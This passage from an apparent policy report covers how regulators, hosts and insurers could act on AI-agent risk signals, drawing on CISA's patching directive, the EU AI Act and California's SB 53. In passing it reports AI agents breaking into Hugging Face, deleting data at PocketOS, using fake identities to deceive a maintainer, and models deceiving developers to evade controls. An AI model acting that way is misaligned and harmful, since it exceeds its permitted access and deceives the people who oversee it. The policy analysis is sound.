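"Check" means that the agency must also investigate whether somebody has already broken in. Under CISA's guidance, the agency should decide within two hours of a listing whether it needs to investigate, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. It should save evidence and install urgent fixes within a day, and finish a report on any break-in within three days.

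The deadlines change with the facts, so there is a rule for relaxing them. If an agency disconnects a public system with an unlisted, automatable flaw that gives full control, its deadline moves from 3 days to 60. If the same type of flaw is listed, the deadline stays at 3 days even when the system is disconnected.

The column for unlisted flaws in public systems is the closest to a leading indicator, because it can require a repair within three days even before anyone has seen an attack. The old system relied only on known attacks. The change matters because ready-made attack tools often appear days, weeks or even years before CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue, according to the security company runZero. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 CISA listed a flaw in MONAI Label, a medical imaging tool, that hackers'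 AI agents had found by themselves in 11 minutes.

Short deadlines are practical only if few flaws qualify for them. CISA found that 1% of the flaws at one large agency would have a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley of runZero, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Agencies already have some practice with short deadlines. In October 2026, CISA gave them days to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026). 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counts around 75 catalogue deadlines in the 60 days to early December.

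A listing doesn't guarantee a repair, especially outside government, where the deadlines are only advisory. According to a Verizon report cited by CyberScoop, organisations fully repaired 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Their median time for a full repair was 43 days. SecurityWeek reports that federal agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline under the earlier rules.

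FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use, requires providers to follow matching rules from 7 December 2026, when the new timelines also become binding on agencies. Providers now have a stronger incentive to act, because FedRAMP will withdraw certification from services that still don't comply after 7 March 2027. The rules also sensibly require providers to assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't.

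The catalogue already prompts action on some agent software. CISA has listed flaws in the LiteLLM gateway, so any federal agency that runs the gateway has to fix them. But the directive covers flaws with identifiers, and an owner's failure to require a login on an MCP server has none. By the directive's logic, such a server should get a very short deadline if it offers a tool that runs shell commands, because outsiders can reach it, an attacker could automate the attack, and the tool may give full control. CISA could extend the deadlines to these servers without waiting for a better forecast, since requiring a login is easy.

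### What AI incident laws require

The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most advanced general-purpose models. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Their providers will have to report a serious incident within 2 days if it disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days if somebody dies and 15 days otherwise, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. Recent amendments delayed this duty until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

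The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) gives early detection of risks as one aim of these reports. A report could warn other users of the same system, but it comes too late for the first victim. Nobody would have to file one because of open servers or leaked keys, however many there were.

Providers of advanced models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission notes that most of these providers have also signed a code of practice. The code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

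Ecosystem data can't trigger these reports either, but it could prompt the AI Office to ask questions. The office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, starting with demands for documents and information. Under Article 90 of the Act, a panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a suspected risk from a model. If decoy servers recorded a wave of attacks that succeeded mainly against agents built on one company's model, the panel could cite that evidence, though the office would still decide what to do.

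California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve harm: a catastrophe, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and model theft or tampering that does the same. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if no harm results. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

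The deletion at PocketOS would not qualify, because nobody was hurt. The UK case in which an agent used fake identities apparently would not qualify either, because the agent was trying to deceive the maintainer of a software project, not the agent's own developer. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Counts from agent software can't trigger a report under either law.

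A US Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, uses broader language. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes an AI system acting against human instructions or outside its intended scope. Read literally, that could cover many of the small incidents that users post on X. But the bill concerns the Department of Energy's evaluations of AI systems, and a definition alone doesn't require anyone to act when such incidents become more common.

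US officials have reacted to individual events. After the OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records, according to IST. These steps were reasonable, but they depended on news coverage and on officials choosing to take an interest. A modest law could require an agency to review the evidence within 30 days of a published measure crossing a set threshold, and let the agency decide what to do next.

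### Which signals suit which actions

The signals in this field are mostly good enough for cheap actions and too weak for expensive ones:

| Who acts | Signal | Action | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | A listed server moves to a new host | Hold the change until the developer confirms it | A short delay |
| Hosting platform | Powerful tools that accept calls without a login | Require a login unless the owner opts out | A few minutes of the owner's time |
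| Insurer | Days a customer takes to disable a leaked key | Change the premium at renewal | One customer pays too much for a year |
| Regulator | Payment tools grow faster than other tools | Request data and inspect some firms | Staff time at the regulator and the firms |
| Government | Severe incidents that share a cause, with confirmed attacks | Restrict a product or a use | Lost business, some of it for good |

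Registries and hosts can start acting on indicators now. Moves to a new host are rare enough in the official registry that staff could confirm each one. Nobody has shown that these moves predict incidents, but a day's delay does so little harm that even a very small chance of stopping a takeover would justify it. A large host can also protect thousands of servers by changing a default, which is almost as easy to reverse as the delay.

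Insurers can use a signal that is wrong about many individual companies, as long as it is right on average. If companies that leave leaked keys working for a month file twice as many claims as others, an insurer can charge them more, even though most of them won't have a loss that year. The insurer first needs to test that link against claims data. Otherwise it may charge careful companies too much and careless ones too little, and attract more of the careless ones.

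Inspections require stronger evidence than automated emails because each one takes time. In the breach forecasts by Liu and colleagues, about one in 290 flagged organisations would have had a reported incident. If each inspection cost $5,000 and always prevented the loss, inspecting every flagged organisation would pay for itself only if the average loss were above $1.45 million. Automated emails that cost $1 each and worked equally well would pay for themselves above $290. A regulator with a similar list should therefore send warnings to every organisation on it and inspect only the worst cases.

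People stop reading warnings when they get too many. Similarly, Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many permission requests. A regulator could therefore send each company at most, say, two warnings a year and use them for the most serious problems.

A rise in payment tools can justify asking firms for data, as in the UK trial, if the count is adjusted for overall growth in tools. It would be a poor reason to ban payment agents, because nobody has linked the count to fraud or losses. Before restricting agents, a government should want evidence of actual harm, evidence that the restriction would remove its cause, and some estimate of how much useful work would stop. A narrow restriction, such as suspending one compromised product, needs less evidence than a general one because it would stop less useful work.

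### Fixed rules or expert judgement

Fixed rules let companies and governments act faster. In the OpenEMR case, attackers began using some of the flaws within 24 hours of their identifiers appearing, so a committee that meets once a month would have acted far too late. A company facing an expensive pause will also be tempted to argue that a particular warning doesn't count, which is easy under vague criteria like IST's and harder under a fixed rule. Agencies and companies can plan for a known deadline, and researchers can later check how often a fixed rule was right.

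The main problem with fixed rules is that the data behind them often change for reasons unrelated to risk. Padilla's count of confirmed servers more than tripled in three days, probably because the scanner had improved. A rule requiring hosts to act whenever the number of exposed servers doubled within a week would have triggered a false alarm. A new version of MCP that hides servers from a scanner could also keep the same rule from triggering. Fixed rules also miss events that nobody planned for, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and companies can learn to stay just below a known threshold.

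Experts can notice a broken scanner or an unfamiliar kind of attack. Few have published forecasts that can be scored, so it is unknown how well they judge the danger from agents. They may also disagree about what has already happened, since a range of IST levels is defensible for the same events.

CISA's system combines human judgment with a fixed rule. People judge whether the evidence of an attack is good enough to list a flaw, and a table then sets the deadline for fixing it. This order suits burdensome actions, because someone checks the evidence before anyone has to act.

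When an action is easy to take and reverse, it seems better for an indicator reading to trigger it automatically, before experts review it. The experts would then have a fixed time to extend, strengthen or cancel the action. If they didn't decide in time, it would lapse, so a faulty scanner couldn't impose a permanent restriction. Where the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, it may be safer for the action to continue until they decide.

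Whoever overrules a trigger should record their reason and their estimate of the probability of harm when they make the decision. The hosting platform in the earlier example could then compare the cost of its engineers' decisions with the cost of following the rule every time. At about one alarm every four or five months, the platform would need more than ten years to collect 30 cases, so several platforms would have to pool their records.
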